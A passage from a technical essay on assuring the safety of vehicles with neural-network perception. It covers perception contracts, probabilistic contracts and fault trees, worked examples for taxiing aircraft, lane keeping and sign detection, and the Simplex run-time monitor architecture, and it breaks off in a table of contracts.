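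The rules cannot be applied during taxiing, because the aircraft's true position is unknown. The program therefore computes a second version of the assumption that refers only to the reports. In the coarse model, this version has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. After each report, a monitor can calculate which command the controller will give and where the aircraft will then be. It stops the aircraft if a report would trigger a dangerous command. This works because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and follows each command exactly. On a real taxiway, wind or a wet surface would soon make the calculated position wrong. Engineers could add this uncertainty to the model, but the program would then allow fewer sequences of reports, and perhaps none.

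The computation scaled well to finer models. Dividing the distance into 101 intervals instead of three increased the model of the controller and dynamics from 99 to 92,709 states and the monitor from 7 to 301. The program took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images to measure how often it makes each kind of error, and used the results in a probabilistic model of the whole system. The aircraft with the monitor never broke either rule. However, the probability that the monitor has stopped it approaches 1 on long trips, though more slowly with the more accurate of two networks. According to the error rates in the paper, when the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight on, there is a 29 percent chance that an incorrect report makes it turn right, and then a 26 percent chance that the next report fails to turn it back. Including the rarer errors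 to the left, the monitor stops about 8 percent of trips after only two reports. These stops would be a nuisance on a taxiway, and an aircraft in the air cannot stop at all.

### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption is the same for every network. A perception contract also takes into account what a particular network does, and under what conditions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function $M$ that assigns a set of outputs $M(x)$ to each true state $x$. Let $h(x, e)$ be the output that the camera and network produce in state $x$ and environment $e$, such as a certain level of light. Let $E$ be the environments that the contract covers and $R$ the set of safe states. The contract has to meet two conditions:

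- Conformance: $h(x, e) \in M(x)$ for every environment $e$ in $E$ and every state $x$ that the vehicle might reach.
- Correctness: if the controller may receive any output in $M(x)$ whenever the vehicle is in state $x$, the vehicle stays in $R$.

If conformance and correctness both hold, the vehicle is safe in every environment in $E$. A large $M$ makes conformance easy to satisfy but correctness hard.

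A car that keeps to its lane is a simple example. The lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, so the middle of the car may be at most 0.9 metres from the middle of the lane. Let $x$ be this offset, with positive values to the right, so that $R = [-0.9, 0.9]$. Once a second the network estimates the offset as $y$, and the controller moves the car back by half of that. Wind and bumps add a shift $w$ of up to 0.1 metres either way:

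$$x_{\text{next}} = x - \tfrac{1}{2}y + w.$$

The car stays in its lane whatever the wind does if $|x - \tfrac{1}{2}y| \leq 0.8$, which means

$$2x - 1.6 \;\leq\; y \;\leq\; 2x + 1.6.$$

This is the weakest condition on the network. In the middle of the lane, the estimate may be wrong by 1.6 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where $x = 0.9$, the network must output at least 0.2, so it can underestimate the offset by at most 0.7 metres.

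Suppose tests show that the network's error is at most 0.3 metres in dry daylight and at most 1 metre in heavy rain. For daylight the engineers can choose $M(x) = [x - 0.3,\, x + 0.3]$, which always lies within the limits above. The corresponding set for heavy rain sometimes extends beyond them. At the right-hand edge it contains $-0.1$, and the controller would respond to that value by steering further right. The engineers therefore have to leave heavy rain out of $E$ or build a better network.

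### Landing by camera

Li and colleagues used perception contracts to analyse a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. It begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A network finds certain points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The environment has two variables, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

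Their program samples images from all these conditions and fits an $M$ that contains a chosen share of the outputs. It then computes every path the aircraft could take if the controller received any output in $M$. If some of these paths leave the boxes, the program removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, splits the set of starting positions into smaller sets and tries again. After 12 rounds, every remaining path was safe. $M$ then contained 92.4 percent of the sampled outputs, against a target of 90 percent.

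The program removed many of the darkest and brightest conditions, as expected. It also removed some with normal ambient light in which glare from the sun hid the runway points, and kept some dim ones in which the sun made up for the lack of ambient light. An engineer who wrote "good light" into the contract by hand would probably have missed both exceptions. The aircraft was safe in all 30 simulated landings under the conditions that the program kept, and unsafe in 8 of 10 under those it removed. Results were similar for a simulated drone that flies through gates, which was safe in all 20 flights under the conditions that the program kept and left its permitted path in 19 of 20 under others.

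### Correcting the network's output

A vehicle cannot check on the road whether an output lies in $M(x)$, because it does not know $x$. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, published in September, therefore use the contract in reverse. For an output $y$, they take every state that could have produced it,

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\},$$

and let the controller act as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous of these states that is still safe. If the camera puts the car in front 30 metres away, and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 34 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 22.

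They tested this in a driving simulator, with a car that had to follow another and stay in its lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two standard networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and hit the car ahead or left its lane in the remaining 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened trips by only 2.8 percent on average. Nine of the 12 remaining failures involved the same controller, while another controller was safe in every scenario. The networks, roads and weather were the same for all three controllers, so whether perception is good enough depends on the controller that uses it. This supports deriving the contract from the system.

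Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car is always safe if $M^{-1}(y)$ always contains the true state. In the 12 failures, $M^{-1}(y)$ did not contain the true state. The proof about one learned component depends on another, because they trained a second neural network on 5,000 examples to produce $M^{-1}(y)$. On test data, that network's output contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time.

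The proof also requires a ranking of states by risk, such that an action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. Braking fits this condition well, since a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 22 metres also brakes hard enough for one of 34 metres, but steering does not. A sharp left turn that keeps a car at the right-hand edge in its lane would push a car at the left-hand edge out of it. When the network's output is so vague that the car could be at either edge, the controller has no single worst case to act on.

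### Failure ports for a perception contract

A perception contract fits the fault tree method from earlier. The network's assumption is that the environment is in $E$, and its guarantee is that every output lies in $M(x)$. The failure port $f^I_{\text{net}}$ is true if the environment leaves $E$, and $f^O_{\text{net}}$ is true if an output falls outside $M(x)$. For the car in its lane, this gives:

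| Situation | Failure |
|---|---|
| Dry daylight, the estimate is wrong by 0.2 metres | None |
| Dry daylight, the estimate is wrong by 1 metre | The network's guarantee ($f^O_{\text{net}}$) |
| Heavy rain | The network's assumption ($f^I_{\text{net}}$) |
| The estimate is correct, but the controller moves the car the wrong way | The controller's guarantee ($f^O_{\text{ctrl}}$) |

The whole car assumes that the weather is in $E$ and that the wind shifts it by no more than 0.1 metres. If $f^I_{\text{car}}$ is the failure of this assumption, the gate for leaving the lane is

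$$f^O_{\text{car}} = f^I_{\text{car}} \lor f^O_{\text{net}} \lor f^O_{\text{ctrl}}.$$

Each of the three is a single point of failure because the car has one camera and no monitor. The leaf for the network now has a precise meaning, so anyone who knows the true state can decide whether the failure has occurred. That was not possible with "the network does not work properly". Both studies also fit the scheme. The eight unsafe landings under the removed lighting conditions begin with a failed assumption, and the 12 driving scenarios that the correction could not fix begin with a failed guarantee.

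However, the failure ports are too coarse for a network that is often slightly wrong. In the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 outputs fell outside $M$, or about 14 per landing. If these errors were spread evenly, a port that becomes true after a single bad output would be true for most landings, and the tree would predict danger in almost every one.

Engineers can avoid this by writing a guarantee that tolerates isolated errors. Suppose the lane-keeping car starts within 0.6 metres of the middle of its lane, and the guarantee allows its network an error of up to 1 metre in one of any three consecutive estimates and up to 0.3 metres in the others. After a large error the offset is at most $0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9$ metres, which keeps the car in its lane. The offset is at most 0.7 metres after one good estimate and 0.6 metres after two. The port for this contract becomes true only if two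 large errors occur within three consecutive estimates or an error exceeds 1 metre. Control engineers already use conditions of this kind. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of research on vehicles, robots and other computer-controlled machines, describes a controller that remains safe as long as no more than a fixed number of measurements are missing in any window of a given length.

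### Is the bound proved or only sampled?

The researchers in these studies prove only one of the two conditions on a perception contract, correctness, and rely on samples for conformance. In the landing study, the safety proof requires every output to lie in $M$, but 7.6 percent of the sampled outputs did not. The study therefore proves that the aircraft would be safe with a network that conforms to $M$, but its own network does not quite conform. The samples support only a statement about the share of outputs in $M$, and only if the conditions in service resemble those in the sample. Li and colleagues name this as a limit of their method. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not attempt a proof of conformance for TaxiNet either, because they consider it infeasible to check formally that the camera and network satisfy the weakest assumption.

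A sceptic would conclude that no one has shown that the network meets its contract. Defenders of the view can reply that the same is true of pumps. No one proves that a pump will deliver water within five seconds. The manufacturer tests it, and engineers put the measured failure rate into the fault tree. By this argument, a contract defines what counts as a failure and shows what follows from it, while tests can provide the evidence that failures are rare. I find no flaw in this as a defence of writing contracts, but defenders who rely on it give up the claim that a formal proof covers the network.

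A proof for the network itself would have to cover every image the camera could produce in $E$. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, show how this can work on a small scale, using benchmark control problems. They model how an image changes with the vehicle's state and with geometric disturbances, and use this to compute a region that the vehicle cannot leave. The guarantee holds only for the modelled images, so it would not cover images from a real camera with a dirty lens.

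### What verifiers can handle

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. An annual competition compares these programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) gives results for seven programs on 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives results for thirteen programs. α,β-CROWN won both times. It can process many kinds of network, including the transformers used in many current vision systems, and the 2026 problems included large image classifiers as well as the small ACAS Xu networks. Both reports still describe the verification of neural networks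 as an open problem.

Perception contracts are hard to verify because of the range of images they cover as well as the size of the network. In a typical competition problem, the verifier checks whether a classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. A perception contract covers every view of a runway, from every position on the approach and in every lighting condition in $E$, and two such views can differ in almost every pixel. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) states that traditional verifiers need too much computing power for realistic vision networks, and that safety is hard to define in terms of images even where newer, approximate methods can process the network. Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the software in their landing study was well beyond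 what verifiers could handle, and neither competition report contains a result that would change this for a complete system of camera, network and geometric calculation.

Rounding is a smaller problem. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated condition by a small margin, so one program could prove a property that another had apparently disproved, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened this rule in 2026, but write that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

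### Who checks the environment?

Even a proof of conformance would hold only in $E$, so something must check that the vehicle is in $E$. The landing study describes the environment by two numbers, the sun's angle and the brightness. A conventional component could check both, because an aircraft can calculate the angle from the time and its position and measure brightness with a simple sensor. But snow on the runway or worn markings would also affect the network, and these two checks would not detect them. Miao and colleagues assume that experts name the environmental factors that matter most. If the experts overlook one, the vehicle can satisfy the definition of $E$ while the network receives images unlike any in the tests.

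The weakest assumption of Păsăreanu and colleagues avoids this problem because it refers only to the network's outputs and holds in any weather. Safety then depends entirely on the monitor, which has to stop the vehicle whenever those outputs become dangerous.

The survey by Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin suggests that researchers often leave such conditions unstated. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 54 percent concerned how the paper models the system, and only 8.5 percent concerned sensors or perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet papers that guaranteed it seldom stated how well perception had to work. Assumptions about the neural networks themselves were even rarer. The survey leans towards papers on modelling and verification, and Li and colleagues note that page limits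 may explain some omissions. It is therefore better evidence of what researchers write down than of what companies check before they put a vehicle on the road.

Proponents of this view have adjusted it in response. In their October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues still want a contract wherever a learned component passes information to a conventional one. The contract should state the sensor quality and operating conditions the component needs, and what its outputs should satisfy when those needs are met. But they write that such a contract is not a formal guarantee by itself and may contain probabilities. They would reserve proofs for the parts of the system that verifiers can handle.

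Supporters of this view also want a learned component to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. In the fault tree, a failed assumption would then lead to the hazard only if the component also fails to report it or the fallback does not respond. For the car in its lane, heavy rain would no longer be a single point of failure. The component would need a second guarantee, that it detects when the environment has left $E$, and engineers would have to test that guarantee in conditions they had not planned for.

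## The view that a learned component can meet only a probabilistic contract

In the landing study, only 92.4 percent of the network's sampled outputs met the perception contract. One response is to put such a percentage into the contract, so that the network has to be right often enough, given how often each kind of input occurs. Supporters of this view accept that nobody can prove a strict guarantee for a network that interprets camera images. They want a contract that tests can support, with a number engineers can enter at a leaf of a fault tree.

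### Why a deterministic network can have a failure probability

Once training has ended, a network always gives the same output for the same input. If it misses a sign in some image, it will miss the sign every time it receives that image. Conventional software behaves in the same way, and aviation guidelines deliberately assign it no failure probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a network can have one anyway, because its inputs occur with certain frequencies. Let $\Pr(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$, and let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ be 1 if the network $f$ gives a wrong output for $x$ and 0 if it gives the right one. The failure probability is then

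$$\Pr(f \text{ is wrong}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x).$$

Suppose a camera at one airport produces only three images, which make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of its output. If the network is wrong on the third image and right on the others, its failure probability is 0.01. At another airport, where the third image makes up 10 percent of the output, the same network has a failure probability of 0.1. A failure probability measured at one airport is therefore a poor guide to the probability at another unless the images occur there with similar frequencies.

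The argument applies equally to conventional software, whose bugs also appear only for certain inputs. In practice, though, a programmer who finds a bug can usually remove it, whereas nobody can correct a network's mistakes one image at a time. Some of these mistakes will therefore remain when the aircraft enters service, and engineers need to know how often they will matter.

### Probabilistic contracts

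A probabilistic contract adds to the assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ a distribution over traces and a level $p$, and requires

$$\Pr(A \to G) \geq p.$$

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) gives an early version. It attaches the distribution to some of the component's inputs and lets the others take any value. The level is the probability of drawing random inputs for which the guarantee holds whatever values the other inputs take. The distribution is part of the contract, so a manufacturer can give it to a supplier and ask for a component that meets the guarantee in, say, 90 percent of runs.

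Because $A \to G$ is true whenever $A$ is false, a component can satisfy the formula on most trips without ever delivering $G$. If an aircraft meets a no-entry sign on only 1 percent of its trips, a detector that never reports anything satisfies "if there is a sign, the detector reports it" on 99 percent of trips. Engineers can avoid this problem by counting only the trips on which the assumption holds.

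Such contracts can also put the probability inside the guarantee. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) gives the example of a room whose temperature must be comfortable with more than 80 percent confidence at any time of day. This guarantee does not determine how likely the room is to be comfortable for the whole day. Suppose one building is too cold all day on one day in ten, and another is too cold for a tenth of every day, at random times. At any given moment, both are comfortable with probability 0.9, but the first is comfortable all day on nine days in ten and the second is never comfortable all day. Similarly, a probability for each image does not determine the probability for a whole sequence of images.

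Learned components are only one reason to want probabilities in contracts. Hampus and Nyberg, who propose a general theory of probabilistic contracts, also mention random hardware failures, communication delays and human behaviour. The human supervisor from the earlier fault trees could also have a probabilistic contract, specifying what share of alerts the supervisor must answer in time.

### Combining two levels

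Suppose one component breaks its contract with probability at most $\varepsilon_1$ and another with probability at most $\varepsilon_2$. The probability that at least one of them breaks its contract cannot exceed the sum, so

$$\Pr(\text{both contracts hold}) \geq 1 - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2.$$

This bound holds however the failures are related. If they never happen together, the probability of a failure is exactly the sum of their probabilities, and any overlap makes it smaller. With $p_1 = 1 - \varepsilon_1$ and $p_2 = 1 - \varepsilon_2$, the level of the combination is $p_1 + p_2 - 1$.

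Delahaye and Caillaud give a slightly better rule, in which the levels multiply to $p_1 p_2$. It requires the two components to have independent random inputs. Two networks that read the same camera image don't meet this condition, and neither does a monitor that examines the image its detector has processed.

The choice of rule matters a great deal when one component backs up the other, but hardly at all when the system needs both. The table uses failure probabilities of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$.

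| Event | If the failures are independent | If nothing is known about how they are related |
|---|---|---|
| At least one component fails (OR gate) | 0.01099 | At most 0.011 |
| Both components fail (AND gate) | 0.00001 | At most 0.001 |

Without independence, the two contracts guarantee only that both components fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails. The pedestrian detector, monitor and fallback from earlier have a hazard probability of about $10^{-5}$ if their failures are independent. From the three contracts alone, engineers can conclude only that this probability is at most $10^{-3}$, so they cannot count on the monitor for any protection.

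To count it, they need the probability required in the earlier calculation, that the monitor fails when the detector has already failed. Measuring this takes many examples of the detector's mistakes, which are hard to collect for a good detector.

### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

Pai shows how to derive a requirement on a network from a safety objective. His example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign. A camera in the aircraft films the view ahead, and a neural network examines each image for a sign. A simple rule then decides whether a sign is present. Pai treats the network, the preparation of the images and the rule as one learned component. The system can also brake by itself, but he leaves that function out.

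The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment classifies a faulty alert as minor, with a limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. Pai takes the component's share from an earlier assessment of a similar design, which allowed $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight for missed signs and halved this because an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average. The component may therefore miss a sign in at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

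In the fault tree, the network's failure is a basic event under OR gates, next to failures of the warning display and other hardware. Pai acknowledges that this departs from normal practice, in which the basic events are hardware failures and errors in conventional software do not appear. He justifies including the network by his definition of failure probability.

The decision rule looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of them, in any order. The component fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let $m$ be the probability that it misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution, and

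$$\Pr(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, m^i (1-m)^{12-i}.$$

Here $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ of the 12 images the network misses. For $m = 0.1$, the first term is $792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. The other five terms bring the total to about $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the budget. The total reaches the full budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which leaves some margin.

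This result makes the network's task look easy, because the rule turns a network that misses one sign in ten into a component that misses one in 20,000. The result is also very sensitive to $m$. At a miss rate of 0.05 the component would fail in about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ of taxi operations, and at 0.2 in about $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$, almost 20 times the budget.

Engineers could also change the number of detections required. If five were enough, the network could miss about 17 percent of images and still meet the budget, compared with about 8 percent if seven were required. But a lower threshold makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 10 percent of images without one, and that these errors are independent. Then about $5.4 \times 10^{-4}$ of sets of 12 such images would contain six or more false detections. Pai's calculation covers only taxi operations with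 a sign. He plans to add false alarms later and says that the current requirements are too optimistic without them.

### How many test images?

Nobody can measure $m$ exactly, because a test uses a limited number of images. Pai applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a measured rate differs from the true one by more than $\epsilon$. For this probability to be at most $\delta$, the number of images must satisfy

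$$\eta \geq \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

He sets $\delta = 0.001$ and makes $\epsilon$ half the distance between the required miss rate and the limit, $0.5 \times (0.124 - 0.1) = 0.012$. These values require 26,393 images. If the network misses at most 10 percent of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112. By the binomial formula, the component would then fail in about $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ of taxi operations, which is half the budget.

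Hoeffding's inequality works for any distribution, so it requires more images than necessary. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which needs only about 6,800 images to meet the same standard. Both figures are valid only if the images are independent and representative of what the aircraft will encounter in service. Twelve consecutive images of the same sign, for example, do not count as twelve independent images.

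### What if the images are not independent?

The binomial formula depends on independence even more than the sample bound does. The aircraft needs roughly 66 metres to stop from its maximum taxi speed of about 15 metres per second if the pilot takes 3 seconds to react. The network must be able to detect the sign from 85 metres away, so it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect its 12 images. The light, the weather and the dirt on the sign hardly change in that time.

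Suppose that on one taxi operation in 1,000, glare from the sun hides the sign in all 12 images. The component's probability of failure per operation is then at least $10^{-3}$, five times the budget. Such rare glare barely changes the average miss rate per image. A network that misses 9.9 percent of signs without glare and all of them with glare misses 9.99 percent on average, which meets the requirement of at most 10 percent. But it fails in about $1.05 \times 10^{-3}$ of taxi operations, while the formula gives $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

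Failures can be more frequent than in the glare example. A network that misses one sign in ten in every image of that sign, and detects the other signs in every image, also has a miss rate of 0.1, but the component fails in one taxi operation in ten. In the worst case, every failure involves exactly seven missed images, and the network makes no other mistakes. A miss rate of 0.1 then allows failures in 17 percent of taxi operations.

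Pai writes that the images are a correlated series, that the network's outputs are therefore correlated too, and that the binomial formula's condition of independence "is not met". He gives two reasons for using the formula anyway. First, the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", because he derived them from it mathematically. Second, he uses the formula only to set the requirements, not to show that a network meets them. Engineers have to test the component against all ten of his requirements with realistic, correlated images.

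Pai's first reason does not hold for the requirement on single images. The derivation assumes independence, and the network in the glare example meets this requirement but not the objective. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the best and the worst systematic behaviour, so the requirements he derives from random behaviour are the minimum a network must meet. But a network with a miss rate of 0.1 whose mistakes cluster can be far worse than one whose mistakes are random, so this minimum is too low.

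His other reason is sound, because one of the ten requirements directly limits failures per taxi operation to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. A thorough test against it would expose the glare problem. But then the miss rate per image is only a target for the designers, and the evidence for safety has to come from complete taxi operations. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the limit is met takes about 15,000 operations without a failure, whereas 26,393 images would cover about 2,200 operations. In 2,200 operations, testers would expect to meet the glare about twice, and they would notice it only if they recorded which images came from the same operation.

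Engineers who know about the glare can add it to the fault tree as a separate basic event and use the additive rule. The other misses take up $5 \times 10^{-5}$ of the budget, so glare may hide the sign in at most $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ of taxi operations, or about one in 6,700. This is only a partial remedy because, as with any common cause, engineers have to identify the glare before they can include it.

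### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Most systems contain parts that engineers can verify and others that they can only test. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines evidence of different kinds. Engineers describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes such as a motorway with varying weather and traffic. They give each component a contract and support it in one of three ways:

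- **Proof:** They prove the contract in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The contract then has a level of 1.
- **Testing:** The tool simulates random scenes, counts how often the contract holds, and calculates a lower bound on the level.
- **Assumption:** They state a level and a reason for it, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification.

Each result has a level and a confidence. A level of 99 percent with 99.9 percent confidence means that the contract holds on at least 99 percent of runs, and that the method used to estimate that level overstates it at most once in 1,000 uses. The tool combines levels with the additive rule, which holds even when components fail together. It multiplies the confidences, which requires only that the tests are independent. It outputs a tree that traces the whole system's result back to the proofs, tests and assumptions behind it.

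Vin and colleagues applied the tool to a car that has to stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three values. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser values are accurate and the median lies within their range, so it is accurate whatever the camera outputs.

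These favourable conditions cover about 35 percent of the scenes, and the proof makes it unnecessary to test them. The tool spent its eight hours of simulation on the rest. It found that the distance was accurate on at least 95.59 percent of runs. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99 percent, so the level for the whole car is

$$0.9559 + 0.99 - 1 = 0.9459.$$

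Eight hours of testing without the sensor guarantees gave only 91.55 percent. Both figures have 99.8 percent confidence.

The size of this improvement is suspicious. In the difficult conditions, perception failed in 5.4 percent of the valid test runs. If it never fails in favourable conditions, according to the proof, it should fail in about 3.5 percent of runs overall. But in the test that covered all conditions, it failed in 6.1 percent, far more than chance would explain. Vin and colleagues do not discuss the difference. At a 3.5 percent failure rate, the same number of runs would have given a bound of about 95.4 percent for perception, almost as good as the 95.59 percent obtained with the proof. Most of the three-point gain therefore seems to come from a discrepancy between the two tests.

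The second case study, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, gives a clearer picture of the benefit. The drone estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. It did not fail in any simulation, with or without the proof. If the true level is $p$, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $p^n$, so for a confidence of 99.9 percent the lower bound is the $p$ for which

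$$p^n = 0.001.$$

The test without the proof had 1,752 runs, which gives a lower bound of 99.61 percent on the success probability. With the proof, the tool simulated 1,738 runs in difficult conditions and counted 1,980 randomly drawn scenes with favourable conditions as successes without simulating them. The total of 3,718 raises the bound to 99.81 percent. The proof therefore roughly halved the failure probability that the evidence could not rule out, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent. This reduction is useful, but 0.19 percent is still almost ten times the budget for Pai's sign detector.

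The researchers took a long time to write the proofs for the car by hand. The AI programming assistant Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so engineers don't have to trust the assistant. The result still depends on the assumptions, and a wrong specification from a sensor manufacturer would invalidate it.

Neither case study includes a neural network. The car's "camera" takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a small random error, and the drone's sensors work similarly. The studies therefore show how to combine evidence about a learned component, but not how to obtain it. Vin and colleagues also do not settle how far simulator results apply to real roads.

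### Checking the probabilities in a new environment

All these levels depend on a distribution of inputs. If an airline starts flying to an airport with more fog, the old level may no longer apply. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating both the probability that the system is safe according to a model and the probability that the model fits the new environment.

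The method has three steps:

1. **Build the model.** Engineers divide the system's possible states into small cells and record what perception reports in each. From these counts they calculate a range for the probability of every report. The ranges are wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent.
2. **Verify it.** A model checker picks the worst probabilities within the ranges and calculates how likely the system is to behave safely. The result is a lower bound, $1 - \beta$.
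3. **Validate it.** Engineers collect new data in the new environment. For each cell, they treat all combinations of report probabilities as equally plausible at first and update this belief with the new counts. They then calculate the probability that the true values lie within the model's ranges. A summary of these results for the whole system is called $1 - \gamma$.

The result is that, with probability $1 - \gamma$, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least $1 - \beta$. Wider ranges make the new environment more likely to fit the model, but they also make the model checker account for worse cases, which lowers the safety bound. Engineers can't improve both probabilities just by adjusting the ranges.

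Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a wall, using noisy estimates of the target's position. In four tests with the original noise, the agent always succeeded, and $1 - \gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78. The researchers then shifted the estimates to one side. In the ten tests with a shift of at least 2.45 units, the agent's success rate was between 2.5 and 50.5 percent, and $1 - \gamma$ was always zero. The check therefore detected every environment in which the safety bound no longer held.

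However, these were easy cases, because engineers can see that an agent is failing half the time without any statistics. They would need the check most for a smaller shift, such as one that raises the failure rate from 1 percent to 3 percent. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments still fitted the model.

The summary for the whole system is also weaker than the nested statement suggests. The theorem requires the new environment to fit the model everywhere. But some cells have so little data that the lowest value over all cells would be close to zero even in a familiar environment. Peper and colleagues therefore report the median. A median of 0.78 means half the cells fit with a probability of at least 0.78, and the other half might fit badly. If the dangerous states are in those cells, the system could be unsafe despite a good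 score.

The safety bound also depends heavily on cell size. For the same agent, it rose from 0.036 with cells 1 unit wide to 0.9998 with cells half as wide. A low bound may therefore mean only that the model is too coarse. Smaller cells require more data and computing time, and Peper and colleagues call this the method's main limitation.

Their other example does use a neural network, to estimate a simulated car's position from noisy images as the car tries to climb a hill. The model has 1,008 cells, with 100 images for each. The verified probability of reaching the top was 0.9991, but the car started near the top, already moving towards it at or near full speed. The researchers tested the network's conformance only under the noise in the original data, so the experiment does not show whether the check would detect a change in the images from a real camera.

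The method compares each report with the true state, so the new data must also include that state. A sign detector at a new airport would need recordings in which someone has marked every sign. Engineers can collect these before the first flight, but a check made in summer cannot test the detector in the low sun of December.

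## The view that safety should rest on a monitor instead of the learned component

Both of the previous views require engineers to establish, by proof or by testing, how well a network performs. Supporters of run-time assurance think a safety argument should not depend on this. They let the learned component drive the car, but a simpler component, which engineers can verify, checks each command and hands control to an equally simple fallback before the car gets into danger.

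The case for this view is strong, because the monitor has an easier task than the network. To prevent a collision, it only has to determine whether something solid is within the car's stopping distance, which is largely geometry. It doesn't have to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post. A manufacturer can also retrain or replace the network without redoing the safety argument, since the argument allows for any output the network might produce.

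### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha pioneered this idea for control systems under the name Simplex. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe its parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a simple verified controller as the fallback, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In a car, the system would repeat these steps several times a second:

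1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where this command could take the car before the next check.
3. If the fallback could still keep the car safe from there, a switch passes on the command.
4. Otherwise the switch passes on the fallback's command.

The third step is the essential one, because the switch must act while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and there is a stationary obstacle ahead. At speed $v$ the car needs $v^2/12$ metres to stop, so the fallback can prevent a collision if the distance $d$ satisfies

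$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{12}.$$

A state that meets this condition is recoverable. It stays recoverable under full braking, because the distance to the obstacle and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount.

At 15 metres per second the car needs 18.75 metres to stop. A monitor that checks twice a second has to act before the obstacle is that close, because the car travels 7.5 metres between checks. An obstacle 20 metres away at one check is only 12.5 metres away at the next, which is too late. The monitor therefore has to reject the command if the obstacle is closer than 26.25 metres. If the command is to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, this limit rises to about 30.6 metres, since the car would be closer to the obstacle and faster at the next check.

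Bansal and colleagues state the condition in general terms. There must be a set of states in which the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the vehicle in the set, and the vehicle must start there. They prove that the system then carries out only actions that satisfy its safety constraints. But the proof covers one step at a time, and the condition concerns only the fallback's actions. A command from the complex controller could satisfy every constraint now and still lead to a state from which the fallback cannot recover. Engineers therefore have to add a constraint that the next state be recoverable, as in the third step above.

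### Which single failures remain?

The contracts for such a car might look like this:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | None | None |
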